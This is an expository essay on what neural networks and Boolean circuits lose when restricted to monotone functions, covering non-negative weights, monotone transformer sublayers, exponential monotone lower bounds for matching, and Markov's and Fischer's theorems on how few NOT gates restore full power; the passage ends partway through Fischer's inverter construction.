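# What neural networks lose when their parts are restricted to monotone functions

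## What monotone means and where the restriction enters a network

A function is monotone if its output never falls when any one of its inputs rises and the others stay fixed. The price of a house is roughly monotone in its floor area and its number of rooms. The comfort of a room is not monotone in its temperature, since comfort rises for a while and then falls. Ordinary neural networks are not guaranteed to be monotone. Training gives them both positive and negative weights, so raising an input may raise the output for some input values and lower it for others.

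Some researchers want to take that freedom away from part of a network, so that the network becomes more predictable and harder to attack. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, did this to some of the layers of a small language model. The obvious worry is what the network can no longer do. Some very simple functions are not monotone, and some monotone functions are far harder to compute with monotone parts alone. How much this matters in practice depends on where the restriction sits, and on what the unrestricted parts around it can supply. ("Monotonic attention", which Rios, Amrhein and colleagues (2021), in *On Biasing Transformer Attention Towards Monotonicity*, studied, is a different idea: it means left-to-right alignment between source and output in tasks such as translation and speech recognition.)

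### Comparing lists of inputs

A network takes in a list of numbers, so "higher input" needs a definition. The usual one is the product order, in which x ≤ y when every entry of x is at most the matching entry of y. *On Positive Computation* (Skapinakis, 2026) illustrates this with strings of bits. The string 001 is below 101, because the only change is a 0 that becomes a 1. But 001 and 100 are incomparable, because each has a 1 where the other has a 0. A function f is monotone when x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). This definition places no condition on how f(x) and f(y) compare when x and y are incomparable.

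Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income (in thousands) and years in their current job. Ann has (40, 3), Ben has (55, 3) and Carla has (50, 1). A monotone score must rank Ben at least as high as Ann. It may put Carla above or below Ann, since Carla earns more but has been in her job for less time. The score need not be linear, so it may stay flat over long stretches or jump at a cut-off. If the bank adds debt, which should lower the score, it can enter debt with a minus sign and keep the same definition. It would have to leave an input with no agreed direction, such as age, unrestricted.

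### Why non-negative weights are enough

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose no weight is negative and σ never decreases, as with the ReLU, max(0, z). Raising x₁ by d then raises the sum by w₁d, which is zero or more, so the output cannot fall. The bias can have either sign, because it adds the same constant before and after the change.

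Stacking monotone layers preserves monotonicity. If f and g are monotone and x ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ f(y), so g(f(x)) ≤ g(f(y)). Cooper and colleagues use this argument to show that any feed-forward network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations is monotone from input to output. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, define a monotone network as one with non-negative weights.

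Here is a tiny loan network with two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, income + 5 × years − 50)
- h₂ = max(0, income − 60)
- score = h₁ + 2h₂

Ann scores 5 and Ben scores 20. Both biases are negative, but the network is still monotone. If the last line becomes h₁ − 2h₂, the single negative weight breaks monotonicity. An applicant with three years in the job then scores 25 on an income of 60 but only 15 on an income of 70.

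Ordinary training can make a weight negative. To prevent this, engineers let training adjust an unrestricted number v and use a non-negative function of v as the weight. The function can be the absolute value, the square or, in the model of Cooper and colleagues, log(1 + eᵛ).

Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. For example, −max(0, −x) never decreases, even though it has two negative weights in a row. Skapinakis calls a function "monotone" based on its behavior and "positive" if some restricted machine can compute it. The distinction matters for what follows because a monotone function can still be hard to build from monotone parts.

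### Gates, circuits and neurons

Much of the mathematics on this subject concerns Boolean circuits, which are older and simpler than neural networks and work on bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. For example, the circuit (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c) tests whether at least two of a, b and c are 1, using five two-input gates and depth 3.

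A monotone circuit contains AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Both gates are monotone, so by the composition argument the whole circuit computes a monotone function. Conversely, every non-constant monotone function can be computed by a monotone circuit. One such circuit takes each input string on which the function outputs 1, ANDs together the bits that are 1 in that string, and ORs the results. The number of these strings can grow exponentially with the number of bits.

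A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value, the threshold, and 0 otherwise. *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (2025) describes it as "a binary neuron". With two weights of 1, the gate computes AND if the threshold is 2 and OR if it is 1. A single gate with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2 computes the at-least-two-of-three test above. NOT needs a negative weight, such as −1 with a threshold of 0, so banning negative weights in a network of threshold gates in effect bans NOT.

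Mikulincer and Reichman use this resemblance to apply limits on circuits to networks. They rely on an earlier theorem that AND and OR gates can imitate any threshold gate with non-negative weights, and that the number of gates needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. So if no small monotone circuit can compute a function, no small monotone threshold network can either. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a 2023 result of Merrill and Sabharwal that relates circuits to unrestricted transformers, the networks behind current language models. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce one pass through it. The gates in that circuit are AND, OR, majority (a threshold gate that checks whether more than half of its inputs are on) and NOT.

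### XOR, and the way around it

XOR, or "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The last column of this table lists each bit followed by its complement, the opposite bit.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | x₁, not-x₁, x₂, not-x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 0 1 0 |

XOR is not monotone, because raising the second bit from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. So no monotone circuit computes it, however many gates it has. A monotone network fails for the same reason, and more layers or training data would not help.

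Now give the circuit all four bits in the last column. Three gates suffice:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (not-x₁ OR not-x₂)

This circuit has no NOT gate and is monotone in its four inputs. The contradiction has gone because (1, 0) has become 1001 and (1, 1) has become 1010, and neither of those strings is above the other. Any two different strings of equal length become incomparable in the same way, because wherever they differ, one now has 10 and the other has 01. The monotone condition therefore doesn't restrict how their outputs compare.

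Circuits of AND and OR gates can compute every Boolean function if they also receive the complement of each input. *Attribute-Based Encryption for Circuits from Multilinear Maps* (Sahai and Waters, 2012) sketches the standard way to convert any circuit to this form. The conversion adds a second copy of the circuit in which each wire carries the opposite of the matching wire in the original. By De Morgan's rule, the opposite of "a AND b" is "not-a OR not-b", so each AND gate becomes an OR gate in the copy, and each OR gate becomes an AND gate. Every NOT gate can then be removed, because the opposite value is already available in the other copy, which leaves negation only at the inputs. The new circuit has at most twice as many gates as the original and the same depth. *Notes on Hazard-Free Circuits* (Jukna, 2020) starts from circuits in this form and defines a monotone circuit as one without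 negated inputs.

Skapinakis proves a version for whole algorithms. Computation without NOT can do anything that ordinary polynomial-time computation can, if its input bits are interleaved with their complements and the length of the output is predictable in a suitable sense.

Complements restore the lost functions, but they do so by making the monotonicity guarantee empty. A loan network that receives both income and minus income can have non-negative weights throughout and still lower the score when income rises, because raising one of those inputs always lowers the other. So for any partly monotone network, we have to check whether the unrestricted parts can pass complements to the restricted ones.

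### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy (2026)* sets out one common kind of layer in two equations:

z′ = Attention(Norm(z)) + z

output = FFN(Norm(z′)) + z′

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores the tokens that token can draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of vectors called values. The feed-forward sublayer (FFN) then transforms each token's vector separately, usually with two layers of weights and an activation between them. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, uses feed-forward layers for arithmetic and attention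 for routing data. The "+ z" and "+ z′" are residual connections, which add a sublayer's input back to its output. Normalization rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread.

Of these parts, only the residual connection is monotone as it stands. Normalization is not monotone because raising one entry can lower another. It turns (1, 2, 3) into about (−1.2, 0, 1.2) and (1, 2, 6) into about (−0.9, −0.5, 1.4), so raising the third entry lowers the second. Attention is not monotone either, because raising a token's score can lower the output. If attention averages the values 10 and 2 with equal weights, the result is 6. A higher score for the second token can shift the weights to a quarter and three quarters, which lowers the result to 4.

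The feed-forward sublayer is the easiest place for the restriction, because the composition argument applies to it directly. An engineer may still have to replace the activation, since GELU, a popular choice, dips to about −0.17 before it rises. Cooper and colleagues restrict only these sublayers, and they state that the transformer as a whole need not be monotone. They also require order to hold along a set of directions fixed in advance, so "higher" means further along those directions rather than larger in each raw vector entry. One way to fix the directions is to train simple classifiers on pairs of prompts in which one prompt is stronger than the other. Cooper and colleagues compare their design to a monotone circuit with negations at its inputs, with negation entering through attention.

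### What the restriction is for

The most obvious reason to require monotonicity is predictability. If a bank can guarantee that a higher income never lowers a score, it can defend its decisions to customers and regulators. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) mentions domains where decisions must be justified and transparent. Mikulincer and Reichman point out that standard training can produce a non-monotone network even from perfectly monotone data. Penalizing violations during training helps only near the training examples.

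The second attraction is that monotone functions are easier to verify. Suppose the bank wants to check that nobody with an income of at most 20 and at most one year in the job scores above 10. If the score is monotone, it only needs to check one applicant, (20, 1), because nobody else in the group has a higher income or more time in the job, so nobody else can score higher. With twenty yes-or-no inputs there are more than a million possible applicants, but two evaluations still give the lowest and highest scores. Sartor and colleagues warn that certifying an unrestricted network as monotone after training can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

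Monotonicity also limits manipulation, because an attacker who can only raise inputs cannot lower a monotone score. This protection does not apply when an attacker can move inputs in both directions. Someone who rewrites a prompt for a language model can do so, since changing one word moves many entries of a vector, some up and some down. Strictly, both this protection and the shortcut for verification need a model that is monotone from end to end. When only the feed-forward sublayers are monotone, the case for robustness has to rest on experiments. In one, Cooper and colleagues found that a word-swapping attack succeeded against 19 percent of examples instead of 63 percent.

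### Three kinds of cost

"Monotone networks are less powerful" can mean at least three things, and the remedies differ.

Representational loss means that the restricted model cannot compute the function at any size. XOR without complements is the standard example. A less obvious example is a ReLU network with non-negative weights. It computes only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot closely approximate a curve that flattens out, such as the square root. The square root is monotone, so the loss here comes from the choice of activation.

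A restricted model that can compute a function may need more gates, neurons or layers than an unrestricted one. For some monotone functions the increase is exponential, which makes computing them practically impossible for large inputs.

Restricting a network to monotone functions can make it harder to train, meaning that it gives worse results for a given training budget, whatever it could represent in principle. Sartor and colleagues trace part of this difficulty to activations that level off, such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. As a rough example, suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs of 0.5 each and random weights of typical size 0.03. If the weights have mixed signs, the products mostly cancel and the sum lands within about 1 of zero, where the sigmoid is steep. If the same weights are made non-negative, the sum is about 12 or 13, where the sigmoid's slope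 is a few millionths, so training receives almost no signal about which way to move the weights. Better initialization or a different activation can reduce this difficulty, but neither would let a monotone network compute XOR.

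## Monotone functions that need exponentially more gates without NOT

AND and OR gates are enough to compute any monotone function, but some monotone functions need exponentially more gates without NOT. These include everyday problems with fast algorithms.

Suppose a firm has n workers and n jobs. The input has one bit for each worker-job pair, n² bits in all, and a bit is 1 if that worker can do that job. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job they can do. The matching function outputs 1 if a perfect matching exists. It is monotone because teaching a worker a new job cannot eliminate an existing perfect matching. A brute-force monotone circuit, an OR of ANDs, needs one AND for every possible assignment of workers to jobs. That is 6 ANDs for 3 workers and about 2.4 billion billion for 20.

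A simple algorithm can fill at least half as many jobs as the best assignment without trying every assignment. It goes through the worker–job pairs in any order and accepts a pair if the worker can do the job and neither is taken yet. Each accepted pair blocks at most two pairs of the best assignment, which guarantees the half. The algorithm can therefore distinguish firms with a perfect matching from firms where no assignment fills half the jobs. As a circuit, it needs a handful of gates per pair, plus some for counting, and its only non-monotone step is checking that the worker and job are not yet taken. Rao (2026), in *Monotone circuit lower bounds from spread matchings*, proved that monotone circuits need at least exp(c√n) gates, for some constant c > 0, to make the same distinction.

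### From a superpolynomial gap to an exponential one

Alexander Razborov proved the first large bounds of this kind in 1985, for two problems on graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. Workers and jobs form a bipartite graph, in which every edge joins a vertex on one side to a vertex on the other. Monotone circuits for bipartite matching need at least n^(c log n) gates, where c is a positive constant. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, though much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Razborov proved a bound of the same form for detecting a clique, a group of vertices in which every two share an edge.

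In 1987 Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana raised the clique bound to roughly exp(n^(1/3)). *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) restates their result for small cliques: a monotone circuit that looks for a clique of ℓ vertices among m needs at least m^ℓ / (2^(O(ℓ²)) · (log m)^ℓ) gates. When ℓ is large but well below log m, this is close to brute force, which checks every group of ℓ vertices in about m^ℓ steps.

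Clique, however, is a poor measure of how much NOT helps, because it is NP-complete and nobody knows a small circuit for it even with NOT gates. Matching is a better measure because it has polynomial-size circuits, but Razborov's lower bound on its monotone circuits was not exponential. In 1988 Éva Tardos found a monotone function that has a polynomial-time algorithm but requires monotone circuits of exponential size.

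Tardos noticed that the clique proof uses only two sorts of graph. The first has a clique of k vertices and no other edges. In the second, the vertices are divided into k − 1 groups and edges run only between different groups, so there is no clique of k vertices, because two of them would have to share a group. The same bound therefore applies to any monotone function that outputs 1 on the first sort and 0 on the second. Tardos built such a function from a graph quantity that always lies between the size of the largest clique and the number of colors needed to give neighboring vertices different colors. That quantity is at least k on the first sort of graph and at most k − 1 on the second, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time by solving an optimization problem over matrices.

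*Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) describes this as both surprising and disappointing. Complexity theorists had hoped that proving lower bounds for monotone circuits would settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. After Tardos's result, an exponential lower bound for monotone circuits no longer suggested that a function was hard for circuits in general.

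Tardos's function is complicated, and later work found simpler ones. In 2019 Göös, Kamath, Robere and Sokolov proved an exponential bound for linear equations modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The input bits specify which equations are present, each of them on three variables. Cavalar and Oliveira (2023), in *Constant-Depth Circuits vs. Monotone Circuits*, define the function to output 1 when the equations contradict each other. That makes it monotone, since a further equation cannot remove a contradiction. Here is a small contradictory system:

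- a + b + c = 1
- a + d + e = 0
- b + d + f = 0
- c + e + f = 0

Any three of these equations have a common solution. But if we add all four, every variable appears twice and cancels, which leaves 0 = 1. Gaussian elimination finds such contradictions quickly by adding equations until variables cancel, but monotone circuits have no comparably fast method.

### The recent bounds, measured in input bits

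Razborov's bound for matching was the best known for forty years, until Cavalar, Göös and colleagues (2025) proved an exponential bound in *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching*. They showed that matching n workers to n jobs needs at least 2^(n^(1/3 − o(1))) monotone gates, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same proof covers an even simpler function called odd factor, which outputs 1 when every connected piece of the graph has an even number of vertices. This function is monotone because a new edge can only merge two even pieces into a larger even piece. An algorithm can compute odd factor in logarithmic space, which is roughly enough working memory to store a few positions in the input.

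*Negations are powerful even in small depth* (Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) obtains a larger exponent with a function from linear algebra. The function is defined by a fixed table of 0s and 1s with N columns, and each input bit selects or omits one column. It outputs 1 if the selected columns have full rank modulo 2, meaning that sums of them can produce every possible column. Selecting more columns never lowers the rank, so the function is monotone. Circuits with NOT compute it with polynomially many gates and depth of order (log N)², which puts it in NC², a class of problems that parallel computers solve quickly. Monotone circuits need 2^(N^(1/3 − o(1))) gates.

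These papers measure input size differently, so the table converts their bounds to use N, the number of input bits. Cavalar, Göös and colleagues let n be the number of vertices on each side, so N = n² and n^(1/3) becomes N^(1/6). Rao lets n be the total number of vertices, so √n becomes N^(1/4), up to a constant factor. The table omits o(1) terms, and c is an unspecified positive constant.

| Function | Proved | Monotone gates needed | Known cost with NOT |
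|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect matching | 1985 | N^(c log N) | polynomial size |
| Tardos's function | 1988 | 2^(N^(1/6)) | polynomial size |
| Linear equations mod 2 | 2019 | 2^(N^c) | polynomial size, depth about (log N)² |
| Perfect matching | 2025 | 2^(N^(1/6)) | polynomial size |
| Odd factor | 2025 | 2^(N^(1/6)) | polynomial size, logarithmic space |
| Full rank mod 2 | 2025 | 2^(N^(1/3)) | polynomial size, depth about (log N)² |
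| Perfect matching | 2026 | 2^(c·N^(1/4)) | polynomial size |

The true gate counts may be higher. Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2026), in *Derandomized Sunflowers and Radical Lower Bounds*, give N^(1/3) as the best exponent they had reached for functions in NC (the wider class of problems with fast parallel algorithms) and N^(1/2) as the best for functions in NP. They conjecture a combinatorial statement that would raise the exponent for NC functions to about N^(1/2). Nobody has proved a bound of the form 2^(cN) for an NP function.

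All these bounds are asymptotic, and some are too weak to be useful at practical sizes. Matching a thousand workers to a thousand jobs takes a million input bits. If we ignore the o(1) term, the 2025 matching bound is then 2^10, or 1,024 gates, which is fewer than the circuit needs to read its input. A bound with exponent N^(1/3) gives 2^100 gates, which would be prohibitive, but the o(1) term makes even that figure unreliable for any particular N. The theorems establish that the gap eventually becomes enormous, but not how large it is for a network of a given size.

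Without NOT gates, a circuit can need more depth as well as more gates. Ran Raz and Avi Wigderson proved in 1992 that monotone circuits for matching need depth proportional to n. With NOT gates and some random bits, depth polynomial in log n is enough.

### Why small monotone circuits fail on matching

Cavalar, Göös and colleagues use the approximation method, which Razborov introduced in 1985. It works by choosing two kinds of test input and showing that any small monotone circuit behaves on them almost exactly like a short list of simple conditions. No such list can tell the two kinds of input apart, so no small monotone circuit can either.

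A test input of the first kind is a random perfect matching, so each worker can do exactly one job, and the correct output is 1. For an input of the second kind, every worker and every job is colored red or blue at random, with an odd number of reds in total. Each worker can do every job of their own color and no others. The correct output is 0, because each worker–job pair contains either two reds or none, so pairing everyone would require an even number of reds.

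With 100 workers, inputs of the first kind have 100 ones among their 10,000 bits, and inputs of the second kind have about 5,000. So the circuit has to accept inputs with few ones and reject inputs with many. This is the opposite of what suits a monotone function, as Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues remark about this style of proof.

Each simple condition is a list of terms, such as "a can do 1 and b can do 2, or a can do 3 and c can do 1, or …". Each term requires a few worker–job pairs and never uses a worker or a job twice. A random perfect matching satisfies a given two-pair term with probability 1/(n(n − 1)), which is 1 in 9,900 for 100 workers, and longer terms are satisfied even less often. A short list therefore outputs 0 on nearly all inputs of the first kind, unless it includes the empty term, which requires nothing and makes the list output 1 on every input. Either way, the list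 is right on only about half the tests.

It remains to turn the circuit into such a list, gate by gate from the inputs upward. Say the circuit has 2^w gates. Each input bit is already a list with one term. After that:

- At an OR gate, join the two incoming lists.
- At an AND gate, combine each term of one list with each term of the other. Drop the combinations that use a worker or job twice, since no perfect matching satisfies them.
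- When a list gets too long, find a group of terms that form a sunflower and replace the group with the part they share.
- Drop any term that has grown beyond w pairs.

A sunflower, in the original sense of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado, is a collection of sets in which every two have the same intersection. The shared part is the core and the rest of each set is a petal. Here is one with three petals, where a–1 means "worker a can do job 1":

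```
               b–2
                |
                |
   c–3 ----- [ a–1 ] ----- d–4
```

It stands for the three terms "a–1 and b–2", "a–1 and c–3" and "a–1 and d–4". The replacement keeps only the core, a–1. The core alone is easier to satisfy, so the replacement never turns a 1 into a 0. It can produce a false 1 on an input of the second kind, if a and 1 have the same color but none of the three petals has matching colors. When a and 1 match, the chance that no petal does is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. With twenty such petals, it would be about one in a million.

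*The Story of Sunflowers* (Rao, 2025) gives Erdős and Rado's short proof that any collection of more than k!(p − 1)^k sets of size at most k contains a sunflower with p petals. For example, nine sets of two elements are enough to guarantee three petals. The proof picks disjoint sets one at a time until it has p of them or no more can be added. If it has p, they form a sunflower with an empty core. Otherwise, every remaining set shares an element with one of the few picked sets, so some element must lie in many of the sets. The proof adds that element to the core, removes it from the sets that contain it, and repeats the argument on those smaller sets.

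Cavalar, Göös and colleagues use a looser kind of sunflower, whose petals may overlap as long as a random coloring satisfies at least one of them with probability 1 − ε or more. They show that any collection of (cℓ log²(ℓ/ε))^ℓ matchings, each with ℓ pairs, contains such a sunflower. Razborov's argument needed a number that grows like 4^(ℓ²), so his lists stayed too long to rule out larger circuits. The new lemma raises the lower bound from n^(c log n) to an exponential one. Cavalar, Göös and colleagues also point out that a sunflower bound Benjamin Rossman published in 2014 would already have given an exponential bound, with a smaller exponent.

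Cavalar, Göös and colleagues set ε so that each replacement errs with probability at most n^(−3w). Each gate needs at most n^(2w) replacements, so together they add at most n^(−w) to the error probability per gate. Dropping long terms causes errors only on inputs of the first kind, with probability far below 2^(−w) per gate. The total error over all 2^w gates therefore tends to zero.

So the final list agrees with the circuit on almost every test. For each ℓ, it contains at most r^ℓ terms with ℓ pairs, where r is of order w³ log² n. If w is much below n^(1/3), then r is much smaller than n, so the list counts as short and is right on only about half the tests. The monotone circuit therefore does hardly better than guessing on these tests. A correct circuit must have w at least n^(1/3 − o(1)).

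The argument fails once the circuit contains a NOT gate. For example, the negated input "a *cannot* do 1" is true for nearly all inputs of the first kind and half of those of the second. A short list without the empty term outputs 0 on nearly all inputs of the first kind, so it is wrong on nearly all of them. A list with the empty term always outputs 1, so it is wrong on half the inputs of the second kind. Either way, negating a single input bit introduces too much error for the summation argument to work.

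The bound for odd factor needs no separate proof, because matching and odd factor have the same correct output on every test input. A perfect matching consists of pieces with two vertices each, and an input of the second kind always has a piece with an odd number of vertices. Rao's stronger bound for matching uses a different second kind of input, in which a limited set of workers and jobs is compatible with every job or worker on the other side, and no other pair is compatible. No matching can have more pairs than that set has members, and Rao uses this limit to show that even the rough distinction is hard.

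### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

Much of the work on how simple a monotone function can be with NOT gates and still be hard without them concerns constant-depth circuits. These circuits have polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates, each with any number of inputs, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input. They are too weak to determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. The class that covers fixed-depth transformers is similar but also has majority gates.

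Michelangelo Grigni and Michael Sipser asked in 1992 whether polynomial-size monotone circuits of any depth can compute every monotone function that constant-depth circuits can. Cavalar and Oliveira showed in 2023 that such monotone circuits cannot if the constant-depth circuits may also use parity gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1. Cavalar, Göös and colleagues then proved the same result without parity gates. For every k, they give a monotone function that polynomial-size constant-depth circuits can compute but that needs N^(c log^k N) monotone gates.

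The result comes from padding odd factor. For any fixed ε > 0, a constant-depth circuit of size 2^(n^ε) can compute odd factor on n vertices. This size is not polynomial in n, but it becomes polynomial in the input length N if the input is padded to N = 2^(n^ε) bits with dummy bits that the function ignores. With ε = 1/8, for example, n equals (log N)^8, so the monotone lower bound of about 2^(n^(1/3)) becomes about 2^((log N)^(8/3)), which is still more than N^(log N).

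The result is superpolynomial and not exponential because padding reduces the gap. In December 2025, Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues listed as open whether any monotone function with constant-depth circuits needs monotone circuits of exponential size, even if the depth of the original circuits can grow like log n. Their November 2026 paper has a related result for constant-depth arithmetic circuits, where the gap is also superpolynomial but not exponential.

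NOT can't help as much in shallow circuits. At depth two it doesn't help at all. W. V. Quine showed in 1953 that if a monotone function is an OR of s ANDs with some inputs negated, it is also an OR of at most s ANDs with none negated. For greater depths, Cavalar and Oliveira show that if a circuit of size s and constant depth d computes a monotone function of n bits, a monotone circuit of size 2^(n − n/O(log s)^(d−1)) can compute it too. This is smaller than the roughly 2ⁿ gates that suffice for any monotone function, but it is still exponential.

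### Functions for which NOT saves little

For some monotone functions, banning NOT does not cause an exponential increase in circuit size at any depth. One example is a slice function, which has a cut-off k. It outputs 0 on every input with fewer than k ones and 1 on every input with more than k. Its outputs on inputs with exactly k ones can be chosen freely. Stuart Berkowitz proved in 1982 that the monotone and general circuit sizes of a slice function are polynomially related, a result cited by Cavalar and Oliveira.

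A monotone circuit can compute the complements of its input bits when the number of ones is fixed. Suppose exactly 3 of 10 bits are 1. Then bit 4 is 0 exactly when at least 3 of the other nine bits are 1. This test is a threshold function, which small monotone circuits can compute. So the circuit can replace each negated input with a threshold test, and two more threshold tests set the output for inputs with fewer or more than 3 ones. Listing each bit next to its complement has a similar effect, because it turns every n-bit string into a string with exactly n ones.

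In the matching proof, by contrast, the inputs to reject have far more ones than the inputs to accept, so accepting inputs with many ones gives the wrong answers. Such inputs may be rare in practice. If each worker can do each job with probability one half, a large firm almost always has a perfect matching, so a circuit that outputs 1 on every input is almost always right. The lower bounds apply to circuits that must be correct on all inputs or on the specially built tests, and they do not show that a monotone model does badly on data from an ordinary source.

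### What the hard functions have in common

Fast methods for all these functions depend on cancellation or on keeping track of what is already used. One fast parallel method for matching uses cancellation. It fills a table with a random number for each job a worker can do and 0 everywhere else, then computes the determinant. For two workers and two jobs, with entries p, q in the first row and r, s in the second, the determinant is ps − qr. Both products are 0 if no perfect matching exists; otherwise the determinant is almost certainly not 0. For n workers the determinant is a sum of n! products, half with minus signs, yet elimination computes it in about n³ steps by subtracting multiples of rows from each other. Elimination is impossible without subtraction, and some polynomials provably need exponentially many gates in arithmetic circuits that can only add and multiply.

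Full rank and linear equations modulo 2 are even more directly problems of linear algebra, and odd factor depends on parity in every part of a graph. Cavalar and Oliveira note that any circuit with NOT gates is equivalent to an XOR of monotone circuits. On this view, NOT is useful because it lets the outputs of several monotone circuits cancel each other.

They also classify problems of this kind by which types of constraints on bits are allowed, such as "these three bits sum to 1 modulo 2" or "if a and b, then c". The input specifies which constraints are present, and the output is 1 if they contradict each other. For every fixed set of constraint types, monotone circuits need either polynomial or exponential size. Every set that requires exponential size is at least as hard as linear equations modulo 2.

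A monotone circuit of polynomial size can work out what a set of if–then rules implies. It repeats a single step: mark c as derived if there is a rule "if a and b, then c" and both a and b are already derived. This step needs only AND and OR, and it never has to withdraw a conclusion. The same holds for finding a path through a network, where each step adds the places reachable from those already found. Monotone circuits handle this kind of accumulation well. They do less well when a solution has to take account of what is absent or already used, or when contributions must cancel. Allowing a few NOT gates does not always help. *Circuit complexity of CLIQUE with a logarithmic negation budget* (2026) cites monotone functions that have polynomial-size circuits when NOT gates are unrestricted, but need superpolynomial size until nearly log n NOT gates are allowed.

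## How few NOT gates restore full power

The fast circuits for matching and linear equations may have NOT gates throughout, but they need very few. Ten NOT gates are enough to rebuild any circuit on 1,000 input bits, however large. The new circuit would be at most about twice the size of the original, plus an amount that depends only on the number of input bits. This follows from theorems by Andrey Markov Jr. (1957) and Michael Fischer (1970s).

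### Markov's theorem

Take a function of N bits, start with every bit off, and switch the bits on one at a time. Along the way the output may rise from 0 to 1 and fall back again several times. Let d be the largest number of falls that any order of switching produces. Markov proved that the smallest possible number of NOT gates for the function is log(d + 1), rounded up, if AND and OR gates are unlimited. (Logarithms here are to base 2.)

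A monotone function never falls, so it needs no NOT gates. XOR falls once, when the second bit comes on, so it needs one:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

The parity of 1,000 bits changes each time another bit switches from 0 to 1. It falls 500 times, so it needs nine NOT gates. No single-output function of 1,000 bits falls more often. Fischer's *The Complexity of Negation-Limited Networks* also covers circuits with several outputs, where a step counts as a fall if at least one output falls. All 1,000 steps can then be falls, and ten NOT gates are enough for any set of functions of 1,000 bits.

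The formula contains a logarithm because each extra NOT gate can double the number of falls. Suppose a circuit has r NOT gates. At least one of them has no other NOT gate upstream, so its input is a monotone function of the bits. As the bits turn on, that input changes at most once, from 0 to 1. The gate outputs 1 before the change and 0 after it, so in each period the circuit acts like one with r − 1 NOT gates. If r − 1 gates allow at most f falls, r gates allow at most 2f + 1: f before the change, f after it, and one at the change. The maximum is therefore 1 fall for one gate, 3 for two, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten.

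Kochergin and Mikhailovich (2015), in *Some Extensions of the Inversion Complexity of Boolean Functions*, proved that replacing NOT with any fixed, finite set of other non-monotone gates reduces the number of non-monotone gates needed by at most a constant, whatever the function.

### Inverting three bits with two NOT gates

An inverter is a circuit that outputs the complement of every input bit. With three bits, each step turns on one input bit and makes its complement fall, so d is 3. By Markov's formula, two NOT gates should be enough to invert all three bits. Building such a circuit is a well-known puzzle.

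Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ mean "at least 1, 2 or 3 inputs are on". All three are monotone. The two NOT gates are:

- n₁ = NOT T₂
- n₂ = NOT (T₃ OR (T₁ AND n₁))

The complement of the first bit is then:

NOT x₁ = (n₁ AND n₂) OR (n₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃)) OR (n₂ AND x₂ AND x₃)

The other two complements have the same form and use the same two NOT gates. The table shows what the formula reduces to for each number of inputs that are on.

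| Inputs on | Input to first NOT | Input to second NOT | n₁ | n₂ | Formula for NOT x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x₂ OR x₃ |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x₂ AND x₃ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If no inputs are on, x₁ is off and the formula correctly gives 1. If exactly one input is on, x₁ is off when that input is x₂ or x₃. If exactly two are on, x₁ is off when they are x₂ and x₃. If all three are on, the formula gives 0.

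The inputs to the two NOT gates are 00, 01, 10 or 11, which is the number of active inputs in binary. Sung and Tanaka's *Lower bounds of the negation-limited circuit complexity* cites a proof that when N + 1 is a power of two, the NOT gates in any inverter that uses as few as possible must receive the count of ones in binary. Once a circuit has the count, it can compute each input's complement with monotone tests on the other inputs, as in the slice functions described earlier.

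### Fischer's theorem

Markov's theorem places no limit on the number of AND and OR gates. Matching needs no NOT gates under the theorem, but a circuit that computes it without them is exponentially large. Fischer showed that ⌈log(N + 1)⌉ NOT gates, the number Markov's theorem gives for the hardest set of functions, are also enough to avoid this growth.

The proof joins the doubled version of the original circuit described earlier, which has negation only at its inputs, to an inverter that supplies the complements of those inputs.

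To build the inverter, Fischer starts from the fact that a bit is off exactly when the following holds for every k: either fewer than k bits are on in total, or at least k of the *other* bits are on. The only non-monotone part of this test is "fewer than k bits are on", the opposite of Tₖ. So the inverter needs the opposites of T₁, T₂, …, T_N. These values always form a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, which makes a kind of binary search possible:

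- Apply a NOT gate to the middle value.
- If the middle value is 1, all the earlier values are 1 too, so their opposites are 0. Only the later half is still unknown.
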